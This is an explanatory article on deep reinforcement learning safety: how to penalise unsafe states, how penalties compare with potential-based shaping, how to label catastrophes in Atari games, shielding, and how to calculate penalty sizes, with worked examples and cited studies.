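# Penalising catastrophic states in deep reinforcement learning

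## What it means to penalise an unsafe state

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program acts, receives a numerical score for the outcome, and adjusts its behaviour to raise later scores. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network stores what the program has learned. Researchers have used the method to play Go, StarCraft and Atari games, and to control robots. But some outcomes are worse than a low score. A robot arm can hit a worker, or a helicopter learning to hover can crash and be unable to continue. The simplest remedy is to subtract a fixed amount from the score whenever such an outcome occurs, without changing the learning method.

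### The agent and its reward

In a simple platform game, a character runs from left to right and has to jump a pit to reach a flag. The program that controls the character is the agent, and everything else, including the character's body, is the environment. At each timestep, the agent receives the state of the game (the character's position and speed, and the layout of the ground) and picks an action, such as run, jump or wait. The game then moves to a new state and returns a reward, which is a single number, such as a few points for each coin or a bonus for the flag. An episode is one attempt at the level, which ends when the character reaches the flag, falls into the pit or runs out of time.

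This arrangement is called a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to the next, a reward function R(s, a, s′) and a discount factor γ. "Markov" means that the current state contains everything relevant to predicting the next one. A single screenshot doesn't meet this condition, because it doesn't show whether a character in mid-air is rising or falling. Atari agents therefore usually receive the last few frames together.

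The discount factor is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The return of an episode is the sum

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

and with γ = 0.99 a coin 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its face value. A policy is the rule by which the agent picks actions, either one action for each state or a probability for each. The value function gives, for every state, the return to expect from there on under a particular policy. A character at full speed on the edge of the pit is in a state of high value if the policy is about to jump, and of low value if the policy keeps running. An action value, written Q(s, a), is the same quantity with the next action fixed in advance.

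The best policy is the one with the highest expected return under the reward the designer supplied. This definition does not rule out falling into the pit. If a row of coins hangs over the pit and the flag is worth little, the best policy may well be to collect the coins and fall in.

A deep Q-network, or DQN, takes in the recent frames and estimates Q, the action value, for each action. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but occasionally takes a random one to keep exploring. It stores each step in memory as a record of state, action, reward and next state. For training, the algorithm draws a random batch of records and computes a target for each. The target is the reward received plus γ times the highest action value in the next state, or the reward alone if the episode ended there. The algorithm then adjusts the network to move its estimate for the recorded action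 towards the target. If the last step of a fall brings a large penalty, the estimate for that step drops. In later batches, the low estimate enters the targets of the steps before it, and the effect spreads backwards until (if all goes well) "keep running" has a low value at the point where a jump would still have helped.

A policy-gradient agent has a network that outputs the policy directly, as a probability for each action. The agent plays part of the game, choosing actions with these probabilities. The algorithm then compares what followed each action with what a second network, the critic, had predicted for that state. The update makes the action more probable in that state if the result was better than predicted, and less probable if it was worse. A penalised fall therefore counts against the actions that led up to it. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common algorithm of this kind,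 also limits how far one update can shift the probabilities. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, class PPO as on-policy, because the policy it is learning also chooses the actions during training. They class DQN as off-policy.

### Subtracting C

The penalty changes one component of the decision process, the reward function:

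R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) − C, if s′ is unsafe

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′), otherwise

Here s is the state before the step, a is the action, and s′ is the state after the step. C is a positive number the designer picks, and an unsafe state is one the designer has declared off limits, such as the bottom of the pit. The game's physics, the available actions and the learning algorithm stay the same. The agent gets no separate signal that the pit is unsafe, only a lower reward on the step that ends there.

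Varys (2024), in *Practical Introduction to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example in which an agent gets 100 for reaching a goal and −1 for every other step, and the designer adds −100 for stepping into water. A six-step route over dry land totals 95, while a six-step route through one patch of water totals −5. Without the penalty, both routes would total 95, and the agent would have no reason to avoid the water.

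Sometimes the original reward favours the unsafe state. *ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love et al., 2023) gives an example with four states, in which every ordinary step has a reward of −1 and the goal is further from the start than the unsafe state is. Reaching either one ends the episode. When actions always have their intended effect and entering the unsafe state has the usual reward of −1, the best policy goes straight there because that ends the episode soonest. When the reward for entering is below −2, the best policy goes to the goal instead, and this change in the best policy is the purpose of the penalty. The paper replaces the reward at the unsafe state instead of subtracting a penalty from it, but the two methods are equivalent in a process like this one, where the ordinary reward on that step is a known constant.

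### A price on falling

*A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) divides methods into two groups, a division later authors still use. The first group changes what the agent optimises, such as by maximising the worst case, weighing return against risk, or maximising return subject to a limit on another quantity. The second keeps the objective and changes how the agent explores, by giving it prior knowledge, demonstrations or a teacher's advice, or by using a measure of risk to guide its choices. A component that blocks unsafe actions before the game executes them belongs to the second group.

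The penalty is a change to what the agent optimises, and its closest relative in the survey is the weighted sum of return and risk. Write out the expected return under the modified reward and it splits into two parts:

expected return under R′ = expected return under R − C × expected (discounted) number of violations

A violation is one entry into an unsafe state. García and Fernández give the general form of the objective as expected return minus β times risk, and cite a 2005 work by Geibel and Wysotzki in which the risk is the probability of ending in an error state. If a fall ends the episode and there is no discounting, the expected number of violations equals that probability, and the penalty C corresponds to β. A one-in-a-hundred chance of falling then lowers the agent's objective by C/100, so the agent will accept that chance for any larger gain in expected reward.

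This also means that the penalised agent still chooses by average return. In an example that the survey takes from Heger, one policy has an expected return of 311 and another has 310 (leaving aside a term common to both), but the first has a worst case of 44, while the second returns 310 every time. An agent that maximises expected return picks the first. Subtracting C changes the averages, but the agent still maximises them. García and Fernández also object that methods that fold risk into the values lose the true long-term worth of an action. In the platform game, a middling action value might belong to a safe route with few coins or to a risky route with many, and the value alone doesn't show which.

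The two groups overlap. García and Fernández note that changing the objective also changes exploration. Once the estimated value of running off the edge has dropped, the agent runs off it less often, both during training and afterwards.

### Why potential-based shaping can't do the same job

Hamilton and colleagues call the whole first group "reward shaping", and many people use the phrase for any adjustment to the reward. This can be confusing, because the best-known result about shaping concerns a special kind of bonus designed not to change the best policy.

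The problem behind it is slow learning. If the only reward is at the flag, an agent that moves at random may go a very long time without seeing any, so designers add smaller rewards for progress. Careless ones backfire. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of a football-playing agent with a bonus for touching the ball, which may learn to touch it over and over and never try to win. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell found the cure in 1999. The designer assigns each state a number Φ(s), its potential, which might be higher the closer the character is to the flag. The bonus for a step is the discounted difference

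F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Now add up these bonuses over an episode of three steps, discounting each as usual:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

When the discounted shaping rewards are added up over an episode of T steps, the intermediate potentials cancel, leaving γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). Designers set the potential to zero wherever an episode ends, so only −Φ(s₀) remains. In a task that never ends, the first term goes to zero as long as γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded. The starting state doesn't depend on what the agent does, so shaping changes the expected return of every policy by the same constant and leaves their ranking unchanged.

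Shaping therefore can't correct a reward whose best policy is unsafe. If collecting the coins and falling in was best under the original reward, it is still best under the shaped one, whatever potential the designer chose. In *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Bahrpeyma (2026) also states the converse, that without further assumptions about the environment or the reward, only bonuses of the potential form (up to a harmless rescaling of the reward) are sure to preserve the best policies. Bahrpeyma also points out that with shaping, the agent trains on the changed reward but is still judged by the original. A designer who adds a penalty, by contrast, has already decided that the original reward is a poor standard for judging the agent.

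A penalty written as a potential, with Φ = −C at the bottom of the pit and zero everywhere else, has no net effect on the return as long as terminal states have zero potential. If the character can climb out, the step into the pit adds −γC to the reward and the step out adds C, and the two cancel exactly after discounting. If the fall ends the episode, the potential there has to be zero, so the agent receives no penalty. If the designer keeps it at −C anyway, the term −γᵀC remains in the sum and can change the ranking of policies, but the potential is then acting as an ordinary penalty.

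During training, shaping can even increase the number of falls. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, trained PPO agents to cross a small grid with a line of lava and one gap in it. Their potentials were negative distances to the goal, zero at the goal and zero in the lava. A step into lava therefore raises the potential from a negative value to zero, which earns a bonus. If distance is measured in a straight line, that bonus is about 0.5 halfway to the goal, compared with about 0.12 for the best step in the right direction. The shaping rewards for a whole episode add up to the same total whether it ends at the goal or in lava, as the proof requires, but an agent early in training has not yet learned what it gives up by dying. Over the first 500,000 of 3 million steps, 22.5% of training episodes ended in lava without shaping and 53.3% with it.

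Khabibullaev and Dandekar also tried lowering the potential of the cells next to the lava as a warning. The death rate was no better, at 56.3%. One reason is that, under the formula, the agent gets back whatever it lost on entering such a cell when it leaves, even if it leaves by stepping into the lava. This mechanism follows from the algebra, but the exact figures are less certain because the grids were small, each condition had ten runs, and the comparison of death rates was exploratory.

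### Why games, and when safety counts

Nobody was hurt in those lava runs, and nobody is hurt when a character in a platform game loses a life. Hamilton and colleagues note that a wrong move in a video game has limited consequences, and contrast this with the catastrophic results others have reported from using reinforcement learning in the real world. Calling a lost life a catastrophe is a stipulation, but it is useful because the learning problem has the same form in both cases. The agent has a reward to collect and a set of states to stay out of, and it starts out knowing nothing about either. In a game, the designer can restart after every fall, let the agent fall thousands of times and count each one. Repeating whole training runs also matters, because results in this field vary a good deal with the random numbers that start a run. To get averages they could rely on, Hamilton and colleagues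 trained 880 agents, with ten random seeds for each combination of settings, which nobody could do with robot arms.

Atari-style games are also convenient because the score usually doesn't go down when the player loses a life, so they already contain a conflict between points and survival.

A game can hide the difference between an agent that is safe once it has learned and one that is safe while it learns. García and Fernández's definition of safe reinforcement learning covers both, with constraints that hold "during the learning and/or deployment processes". A penalty mainly affects the safety of the finished agent. The agent receives the −C only on a step that ends in the pit, so an agent that starts from nothing has to fall in before it can learn to stay out. It usually has to fall in many times, because a network doesn't learn much from one example. More generally, García and Fernández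 say that in a high-risk environment it is impossible for an agent to avoid undesirable situations completely without some knowledge from outside its own experience.

The unshaped lava agents illustrate the gap between safety during training and the safety of the finished policy. In the first 50,000 steps, 61% of their episodes ended in lava. By the end of training, 1.8% did. When the agents always took their most probable action, they never died, although they ran out of time in 38% of episodes. They learned to avoid lava without an explicit penalty, because death ended the episode with no reward. Someone who looked only at the finished policy would call it safe, even though the deaths during training would have been expensive with real equipment.

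Varys sums up reward modification as giving "safety only during the deployment phase". This is right that the method doesn't make training safe, but it somewhat overstates safety during deployment. The finished agent is safe only if C was large enough to make the safe policy the best one and training found that policy.

Whether safety during training matters depends on where the agent learns. If it trains in a simulator and the designer then freezes its network and deploys it, falls in training waste computing time but do little other harm. García and Fernández mention a 2009 helicopter control contest that scored entrants on their performance after the learning phase. They argue that for real robots that learn on the job without a simulator, crashes during learning matter too.

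## Choosing and labelling the unsafe states

The penalty applies "if s′ is unsafe", and a designer has to turn that condition into a test that a program can run at every step. A rule like "Do not fall into pits" has to be expressed in terms of something the program can read, such as the number of lives left, the contents of the console's memory or the pixels on the screen. The agent doesn't need access to the data used in the test. It can learn from the screen while a few separate lines of code read the memory and subtract C.

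### Lives, score, memory and pixels

The lives counter is the easiest signal to use. Researchers usually train Atari agents through the Arcade Learning Environment, software that runs the games in an emulator and reports the score and the number of lives after each step. The test labels a state unsafe if the agent has fewer lives than it had one step earlier. This gives one label per death, even if the character then lies at the bottom of a pit for many steps.

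But players don't lose a life every time they fall. In the Atari game *Pitfall!*, a player who falls down a hole loses 100 points, according to the manual hosted by Atari Online (2024). Activision's Intellivision manual lists open holes and rolling logs as "lesser" hazards, which make the player lose points, and quicksand and tar pits as "catastrophic" ones, which make the player lose a life. A test based on lost lives would therefore penalise the tar pits but not the holes. Testing for a falling score would detect the holes, but it would also detect the logs.

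The lives counter also can't distinguish between causes of death. Giacobbe, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2021), in *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience*, met this problem in *Assault*, a shooting game in which the player's gun overheats if fired too often. The player loses a life when the gun overheats or an enemy laser hits, but overheating is much easier to avoid. In some games, the score is enough to detect the unsafe state. In *Boxing*, the agent is knocked out when the opponent has landed 100 hits, and nothing else takes points away, so the test only has to add up the negative rewards until they reach −100.

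The console's memory contains far more detail. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012), which introduced the software, explains that the Atari 2600's 128 bytes of memory must hold a game's complete internal state, including positions and timers. Two small exceptions are that some cartridges carried extra memory and that, according to *Estimates for the Branching Factors of Atari Games* (2021), the state also includes the paddle's position in the six supported games with a paddle controller. In the platform game, a test that reads this memory could label a fall as soon as the character's height drops below ground level.

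The designer first has to find which byte stores the height. For *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari* (2019), Anand and colleagues worked through annotated copies of the games' machine code and verified the important variables for 22 games. Even the right byte may not give an object's position on screen, because games often add an offset when they draw the object (*OCAtari*, 2023). Giacobbe and colleagues found memory hard to interpret even for simple properties, and used lives, score and pixels instead.

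A pixel test checks for certain colours in certain places, or tracks an object across the screen. It can detect a single cause of death, such as the overheating gun. In the platform game, it might check for the character's colour below the ground line, between the two edges of the pit. This test would fail on a level with lower ground, or whenever something else covered the character. Giacobbe and colleagues report that pixel tests took by far the most work and were the most error-prone.

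### What a wrong label teaches

Suppose the penalty C is 100, the coins over a pit are worth 80, and falling has no other effect on the score. If the test detects every fall, an agent that takes the coins and falls in loses 20 points overall. If the test detects only a random 60% of falls, the expected penalty is 60 and the agent gains 20 points on average. The designer can correct for this by raising C to about 167.

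If the test for unsafe states systematically misses some of them, no value of the penalty C will correct the error. For example, if the test detects pits with brick edges but not pits with grass edges, the agent receives no penalty for falling into a grass-edged pit. Given a choice between two otherwise equal routes, each with some risk of falling, it will learn to take the one with the unlabelled pits.

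False alarms make the agent avoid harmless things. If the test flags a safe tunnel as a pit, the agent learns to stay out of the tunnel, and if the tunnel is the only way to the flag, it may stop trying to finish the level. False alarms that occur at random on 1% of steps, with C at 100, subtract an average of 1 point per step from the agent's reward. The same per-step penalty made ending the episode early attractive in Nangue Tasse and colleagues' four-state example.

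### A jump already in mid-air

Even a perfect test for the bottom of the pit doesn't show when the agent made its mistake. In a game that lets the player steer a little in the air, two characters could be at the same height above the middle of the pit. One jumped at full speed and will reach the far side unless it steers back. The other jumped too slowly and will fall whatever the player does. Neither has reached the bottom, so neither is in an unsafe state yet, but both are in danger states, meaning that they could reach an unsafe state within a few steps. Only the slow character is in an irrecoverable state, and a still picture wouldn't show the difference.

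*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) defines an irrecoverable state as one that is not itself unsafe, but from which every sequence of actions leads to an unsafe state. An example is a car that hasn't hit a pedestrian yet but is too close and moving too fast to stop in time. The paper assumes that any irrecoverable state must lead to a violation within some fixed number of steps. In the car example, the agent has to look no further ahead than the time it needs to brake to a halt. An agent that could predict perfectly over that horizon could avoid irrecoverable states as well as unsafe ones.

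*Dead-ends and Secure Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Fatemi, Sharma and colleagues, 2019) defines a dead-end in a stochastic environment as a state from which a bad ending follows with probability 1, whatever the agent does. The paper assumes that the environment signals the bad ending when it happens, but not the entry into the dead-end, which may happen much earlier. When a task has many dead-ends and distant rewards, ordinary exploration can take a prohibitive number of training steps.

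*Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game of platforms and ladders, has many dead-ends. If the hero steps off the top platform, he falls to his death, and the emulator accepts actions during the fall even though they have no effect. In *Reinforcement Learning via Reasoning from Demonstration*, Torrey (2020) trained agents to leave the first room without losing a life. After about 25 million actions, they succeeded in about 90% of attempts. She then changed the interface so that an action that began a jump or a fall lasted until the hero landed, and the agents reached the same success rate in about 2% of the training time. The change covered safe jumps as well as fatal falls, so dead-ends account for only part of the gain. Still, the result shows how much training an agent can spend on steps where its choices make no difference.

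### Where to put the penalty

The designer can penalise the fall itself, the last avoidable mistake, or being near the edge.

Penalising the fall requires the least knowledge, because the designer only has to recognise the bottom of the pit. The learning algorithm then has to identify which earlier action caused the fall. This makes learning slower, because the penalty arrives after a string of steps that didn't matter.

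Penalising the last avoidable mistake means subtracting C on the step that makes the fall certain. Each jump that ends in a fall still incurs one penalty, so without discounting the best policy is the same as with a penalty on the fall. The agent instead receives the penalty on the step where it could have acted differently. But the designer then needs to know which states are irrecoverable, which requires knowing how the environment behaves. Thomas and colleagues deliberately don't ask for this. Their engineer names only the unsafe states, and the algorithm learns a model of the environment and predicts a few steps ahead (ten, in their experiments with simulated robots) to detect danger earlier.

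If the game runs in an emulator, a search can find these points. Tappler and colleagues did this for *Super Mario Bros.* in *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning* (2022). Their program tried one action after another, backed up whenever Mario died, and continued until it found a route to the end of the level. They call a state a boundary state if it is not yet doomed but one of its possible next states is. The search marked a boundary state wherever it backed out of a doomed branch next to the successful route.

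Tappler and colleagues used the boundary states to test agents, not to place penalties. They started trained agents from these states and let them play for 40 steps, ten times each. Although the agents had learned with a large negative reward for losing a life, one that could only run and jump to the right failed about 10% of the tests, and the one with the largest set of actions failed about 38%. These aren't death rates in ordinary play, because the search picked the starting points and an agent might rarely reach them on its own. *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) objects that the method relies on a single successful route with boundary states for every unsafe state, so it could miss hazards in more complex environments.

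A penalty for being near the edge is easy to write and gives an early warning, but it also penalises correct play, because a character has to run up to the edge to jump the pit. If it spends four steps in the penalised zone at 5 points each, it loses 20 points on every successful crossing. If the flag and coins beyond the pit are worth less than that, the best policy is to stay on the near side. Even if they are worth more, the agent may jump earlier to lose fewer points, leaving less margin for landing. Unlike with Khabibullaev and Dandekar's warning cells, the agent doesn't get the lost points back when it leaves the zone.

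Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery*, similarly say that over-cautious methods in general severely hinder exploration. They argue for drawing the boundary exactly at the dead-ends, where it restricts the agent least. An agent can learn this boundary from experience. It can also learn a looser measure of danger, as Lipton and colleagues showed with a network that predicts approaching catastrophes. For a designer labelling states by hand, penalising the fall is the sensible starting point, because trying to penalise doomed jumps risks penalising good ones by mistake.

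### Forty-three properties for Atari games

Giacobbe and colleagues wrote their labels to check whether leading Atari agents were safe. They defined 43 properties by hand for 30 or 31 games (the paper gives both numbers), and each property divides a game's states into safe and unsafe. Not losing a life is a property in every game that has lives. Others are more specific, such as not stepping out of bounds in the basketball game *Double Dunk*. Some have little to do with safety in the usual sense, such as one in *Bowling* that marks any failure to score a strike as unsafe. Giacobbe and colleagues call the choice of properties "highly subjective", and any total of violated properties depends on it.

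To make the results easier to interpret, they picked out two kinds of easy property. A property is shallow if the agent could always have avoided violating it by acting differently within the last 10 frames, which is close to what Saunders and colleagues call a "locally avoidable" catastrophe. Keeping the gun cool in *Assault* is shallow, because the player can always stop firing just before it overheats. A property is minimal if an agent must satisfy it to reach 10% of a human reference score, such as hitting at least one pin in *Bowling*. This minimal property isn't shallow, because the player throws the ball hundreds of frames before it misses the pins.

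To choose the agents, they surveyed 29 algorithms and kept the best performers that had published networks, already trained and benchmarked. These were A3C, a policy-gradient method, and three relatives of DQN: Ape-X, IQN and Rainbow. They added the original DQN for comparison. Some of the five types had more than one implementation, so there were seven agents.

Once an Atari game is running, the same actions always produce the same result, and these agents always respond to the same situation in the same way. Playthroughs could therefore differ only in how long the game idled before the agent took over. Giacobbe and colleagues used 30 different idle times and followed every playthrough to its end. An agent satisfied a property only if all 30 playthroughs stayed safe. Because no other playthroughs are possible in this setting, a pass amounts to a proof, but it doesn't cover other settings,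 such as the common one in which the emulator sometimes repeats the previous action.

Of the 301 combinations of agent and property, 72 passed, or about 24%. Every agent violated 24 of the 43 properties, and every agent satisfied only four, three of which were minimal. For most combinations, either all 30 playthroughs were safe or none were. These counts don't support the paper's milder conclusion that most agents satisfy most properties most of the time. In a shorter version of the paper, Giacobbe and colleagues list 42 properties and six agents, but still report 24 properties that every agent violated and four that every agent satisfied. They define a minimal property differently there, as one that random play satisfies more than half the time, and count all four as minimal.

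The agents' failures didn't match what people find difficult. Some agents never died in games where people find that hard, yet every agent let the gun overheat in *Assault*. Agents with higher scores tended to be safer (correlation 0.69), but no algorithm reached 50% on the safety measure. All these agents learned from the game score, with no added penalty for breaking the properties, so the study shows how much an unmodified reward leaves out but doesn't test whether a penalty would have prevented these failures.

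### Repair by looking ahead

Giacobbe and colleagues repaired some of the failures without retraining by adding a shield, a component outside the agent that can replace its unsafe actions. Before each move, the shield uses the emulator to simulate possible continuations over the next few steps. It allows the agent's preferred action if that action has a safe continuation, and otherwise picks the agent's next most preferred action that has one. If no action has one, the agent's original choice stands.

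The computation required grows quickly as the shield looks further ahead. With 18 possible actions, there are 18⁵, or about 1.9 million, five-step sequences. The shield avoids most of this work by checking the agent's own plan first and searching for alternatives only if that plan leads to a violation.

Giacobbe and colleagues set the lookahead to five steps and applied the shield to DQN and IQN agents. Both agents then satisfied all the shallow properties (elsewhere, Giacobbe and colleagues say that three steps were enough for the simple ones). But for 26 properties with DQN and 21 with IQN, no playthrough was safe, with or without the shield. Five steps are too few when the violation depends on an action taken hundreds of frames earlier, such as releasing a bowling ball. The shielded agents also scored only marginally higher on average. Giacobbe and colleagues offer this as an explanation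 for why ordinary training hadn't removed the violations, since the agents had little to gain from avoiding them.

In *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration* (2023), Goodall and Belardinelli illustrate the problem of short lookahead with a robot on a grid where a conveyor belt leads to acid. A robot that looks two squares ahead steps onto the belt before the acid is in range, and can't get off once it is. Their shield predicts the future with a learned model of the game instead of the emulator, and uses a network to estimate the danger beyond the end of that prediction. In a follow-up, *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023), they describe an earlier shield with a 15-step lookahead as still fairly short-sighted.

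Goodall and Belardinelli reused the Atari labels to count violations during training, with and without their shield. Each agent trained for 40 million frames.

| Game | Violations without shield | Violations with shield | Best score without shield | Best score with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Assault* | 11,726 | 8,579 | 34,753 | 57,504 |
| *Seaquest* | 15,697 | 4,889 | 11,400 | 7,040 |

They trained only one agent per condition, so chance could explain some of these differences, particularly in the scores. Still, judging by the unshielded counts, a newer algorithm (DreamerV2, which learns inside its own model of the game) doesn't seem to stop violating these properties just by learning to score. A shield can also raise false alarms. Goodall and Belardinelli set theirs to err towards stepping in too often, rather than too rarely, when its estimates were uncertain.

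Goodall and Belardinelli's label for *Seaquest*, a submarine game, also shows how much judgement goes into deciding what is unsafe. They treat being hit and running out of oxygen as unsafe, but also surfacing with a rescued diver while there is plenty of oxygen left. The game allows this, but they consider that it makes the game unnecessarily hard. An agent penalised according to this label would learn their view of good play as well as how to survive.

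### Only what someone foresaw

All these methods need a person to think of the catastrophe beforehand and find a way to detect it. Thomas and colleagues observe that engineers often have an idea of what should count as a violation, such as a robot hitting itself or a car driving on the wrong side of the road. Their algorithm can work out which states lead to the violations it has been given, but it can't add new kinds.

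In a game, the lives counter partly hides this problem. It drops even for hazards the agent's designer never thought of, because the game's programmers thought of them and made the player lose a life. A real robot has no such counter, and even in a game, the counter covers only what the programmers chose to punish.

Suppose a later level of the platform game has a ceiling that crushes the character, but the designer has labelled only pits as unsafe. The agent receives no penalty for being crushed, so it learns to avoid the ceiling only to the extent that being crushed reduces its ordinary reward. If the designer also uses the pit test to count violations, the count for that level can be zero however often the ceiling crushes the character.

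## How large the penalty must be

Once a program can detect a fall, the designer has to choose the penalty C. If C is too small, the best policy may still fall into the pit often. If C is too large, the best policy may stay so far from the pit that it never reaches the flag. A small example gives exact values for both limits.

### The pit, worked through

Suppose the agent has three options. Jumping the pit earns 10 for the flag, but one jump in ten ends in a fall. A detour earns the same 10 less 4 in walking costs, with a 2% risk of falling. Standing still until time runs out earns 0 and carries no risk. A fall ends the episode without the flag, so (ignoring discounting) the expected returns are:

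jump: 0.9 × 10 − 0.1C = 9 − 0.1C

detour: 0.98 × 10 − 4 − 0.02C = 5.8 − 0.02C

stand still: 0

| Penalty C | Jump | Detour | Stand still | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 5.8 | 0 | Jump |
| 40 | 5 | 5 | 0 | Jump or detour |
| 100 | −1 | 3.8 | 0 | Detour |
| 290 | −20 | 0 | 0 | Detour or stand still |
| 400 | −31 | −2.2 | 0 | Stand still |

The agent jumps when the penalty C is below 40, takes the detour when C is between 40 and 290, and stands still when C is above 290. Over 100 attempts, switching from the jump to the detour prevents eight falls and loses 320 points, or 40 points per fall prevented. Switching from the detour to standing still prevents only two more falls and loses 580 points, or 290 per fall prevented. The agent makes each switch when C exceeds the points lost per fall prevented.

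In general, the agent prefers the safer of two options when

C > reward given up / risk removed

where the reward given up is the difference in expected reward before the penalty, and the risk removed is the difference in the probability of falling. The threshold is in the same units as the reward. If the designer doubles every reward in the game, the limits become 80 and 580. (This assumes that the learning algorithm doesn't clip rewards before the agent learns from them.)

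The limits also depend on the risks, which the designer usually has to guess. If the detour's true risk is 4% instead of 2%, the agent takes it only when C is between about 57 and 140. If the agent gets better at jumping and falls 5% of the time instead of 10%, the jump remains the best option until C reaches about 123, so a penalty of 100 would no longer make it take the detour.

An agent at the start of training is much clumsier than this. If it falls on a fraction q of its detours, the detour is worth 6 − q(10 + C), which is better than standing still only if q is below 6/(10 + C). That limit is 10% when C is 50, about 5.5% when C is 100, and 2.3% when C is 250. With all three penalties, the detour is the best option for a skilled agent, but the larger ones give a beginner more reason to stand still, and it gets no practice while it does.

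### Behaviour that no penalty selects

Raising C can make the agent switch straight from the riskiest option to the safest way of finishing, skipping the options in between. For example, if the level had a fourth option, a ladder that earned 6.5 on average with a 5% risk, its reward and risk would both lie between those of the jump and the detour, but no penalty would make the agent choose it. At C = 40, the jump and the detour are both worth 5, while the ladder is worth only 4.5. The jump is better than the ladder at any smaller penalty, and the detour is better at any larger one.

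Weights & Biases' *Tuning Safety Penalties in Reinforcement Learning* describes an abrupt change of this kind in SafeLife, a set of grid puzzles in which the agent should do its task without disturbing other things. In a task where the agent had to remove patterns from the grid, small penalties for side effects made little difference to safety or performance. When the penalty rose above about 0.35, performance dropped quickly and side effects fell to near zero soon afterwards, because the agent gave up the task. No intermediate penalty gave good results on both measures.

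The general rule can explain an abrupt switch, but not a drop in performance without any improvement in safety. An agent that had found the best policy for every penalty would never give up reward without getting fewer side effects in return, so training had probably not found the best policy at those settings. A sweep over penalties can therefore look worse than the arithmetic predicts, because the results also depend on how well the agent learns at each setting.

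### A bound for the worst case

The general rule requires the reward and risk of every option, which a designer rarely knows before training. Thomas and colleagues derive a penalty that requires only the lowest and highest possible reward per step (r_min and r_max), the discount factor (γ), and their limit on the number of steps between an irrecoverable state and the violation (H).

Their penalty works slightly differently from a single subtraction. The unsafe state is absorbing, which means that the agent can never leave it, and it receives −C on every step from then on. The proof compares the best possible outcome of an unsafe action with the worst possible outcome of a safe one. At best, an agent that takes an unsafe action collects r_max for H steps and then −C forever:

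[r_max(1 − γᴴ) − Cγᴴ] / (1 − γ)

At worst, an agent that takes a safe action can stay safe forever and collect r_min on every step, for a total of r_min / (1 − γ). The safe action is certain to be better if the first quantity is smaller than the second. Multiplying both sides by (1 − γ) and solving for C gives

C > (r_max − r_min) / γᴴ − r_max

In practice an episode usually ends at a violation, so the designer charges the whole stream of penalties at once, as a lump sum of C / (1 − γ). For rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the bound gives:

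| Steps to violation, H | C per step | Lump sum |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.11 | 10.6 |
| 100 | 1.73 | 173 |

Ten steps at the maximum reward are worth about 9.6 points after discounting, and a one-off penalty of 10.6 that arrives ten steps later is also worth about 9.6 at the time of the decision. When H is 100, the agent could collect 63 points before the violation, and discounting would reduce the penalty to 37% of its original size. A slow catastrophe needs a larger penalty for both reasons. In the platform game, a pit with a long slide lined with coins would need a larger C than a sheer drop.

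The bound is sufficient but often much larger than necessary, because it must cover the case where the unsafe route gives the maximum reward on every step and the safe route gives the minimum. If safe play in a particular game also yields high reward, a smaller penalty is enough.

It also assumes that the same action in the same state always has the same result. This rules out the pit example, where one jump in ten fails at random. Thomas and colleagues sketch an extension to random outcomes in an appendix. They call an action p-safe if the agent can keep the probability of an eventual violation below p after taking it. They assume that any other action leads to a violation within H steps with probability at least q. Their formula for C then divides by qγᴴ − p, which corresponds to the risk removed.

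But they also note that q can't be larger than p. If it were, the divisor would be negative, and with rewards between 0 and 1 no positive C would satisfy the condition they started from. The general rule shows why. If one action has a risk just below p and another has a risk of exactly p, choosing the first removes almost no risk, so the penalty needed to guarantee that choice has no upper limit.

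The formula gives an answer if safe and unsafe actions differ in risk. With risks of 2% and 10%, as in the pit example, and the same rewards and discount factor as before, H = 10 gives a C of about 13 per step. This is equivalent to a lump sum of about 1,300, compared with the 10.6 that was enough when outcomes were certain.

### Tests on simulated robots

Thomas and colleagues built the bound into their algorithm for looking ahead with a learned model. After every episode, the algorithm recalculates C from the lowest and highest rewards so far, so the designer doesn't choose C directly.

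They tested it on four simulated robots: a one-legged hopper, a "cheetah", a four-legged "ant" and a humanoid. Each robot earned reward for moving forwards, minus a small amount for effort. An episode ended in a violation if the robot fell over or, for the cheetah, touched the ground with its head. The standard versions of three of these tasks also give a constant bonus for every step the robot stays up. Thomas and colleagues removed this bonus because it would have built safety into the task reward.

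Over five runs per method, the algorithm earned similar or better returns than four other safe-learning methods, with far fewer violations. Those four methods didn't learn a model of the environment, however, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the penalty from the effect of the model. Comparing the algorithm with a version of itself in which C is zero is a fairer test of the penalty. That version learned about as efficiently but had more violations.

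They also tried fixed values of C instead of the calculated one. Larger values led to substantially fewer violations, but the robots gained reward more slowly. The bound guarantees only that the best policy is safe, so it doesn't rule out this slowdown.

The experiments don't test the guarantee. For a learned model, the proof requires that the set of predictions always include the true next state and that the agent plan for the worst prediction. The algorithm used in the experiments averages over several models instead, because planning for the worst prediction made it too cautious to explore. Its results are evidence that a penalty of roughly this size is useful, and the violations that remained during training are compatible with the theory.

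### When a larger penalty does no harm

In the pit example, a penalty above 290 stops the agent from finishing the level. Massiani, Heim and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Safe Value Functions* (2021). They prove that there is always a finite penalty above which every optimal policy is both safe and optimal for the task, and that increasing the penalty further does no harm.

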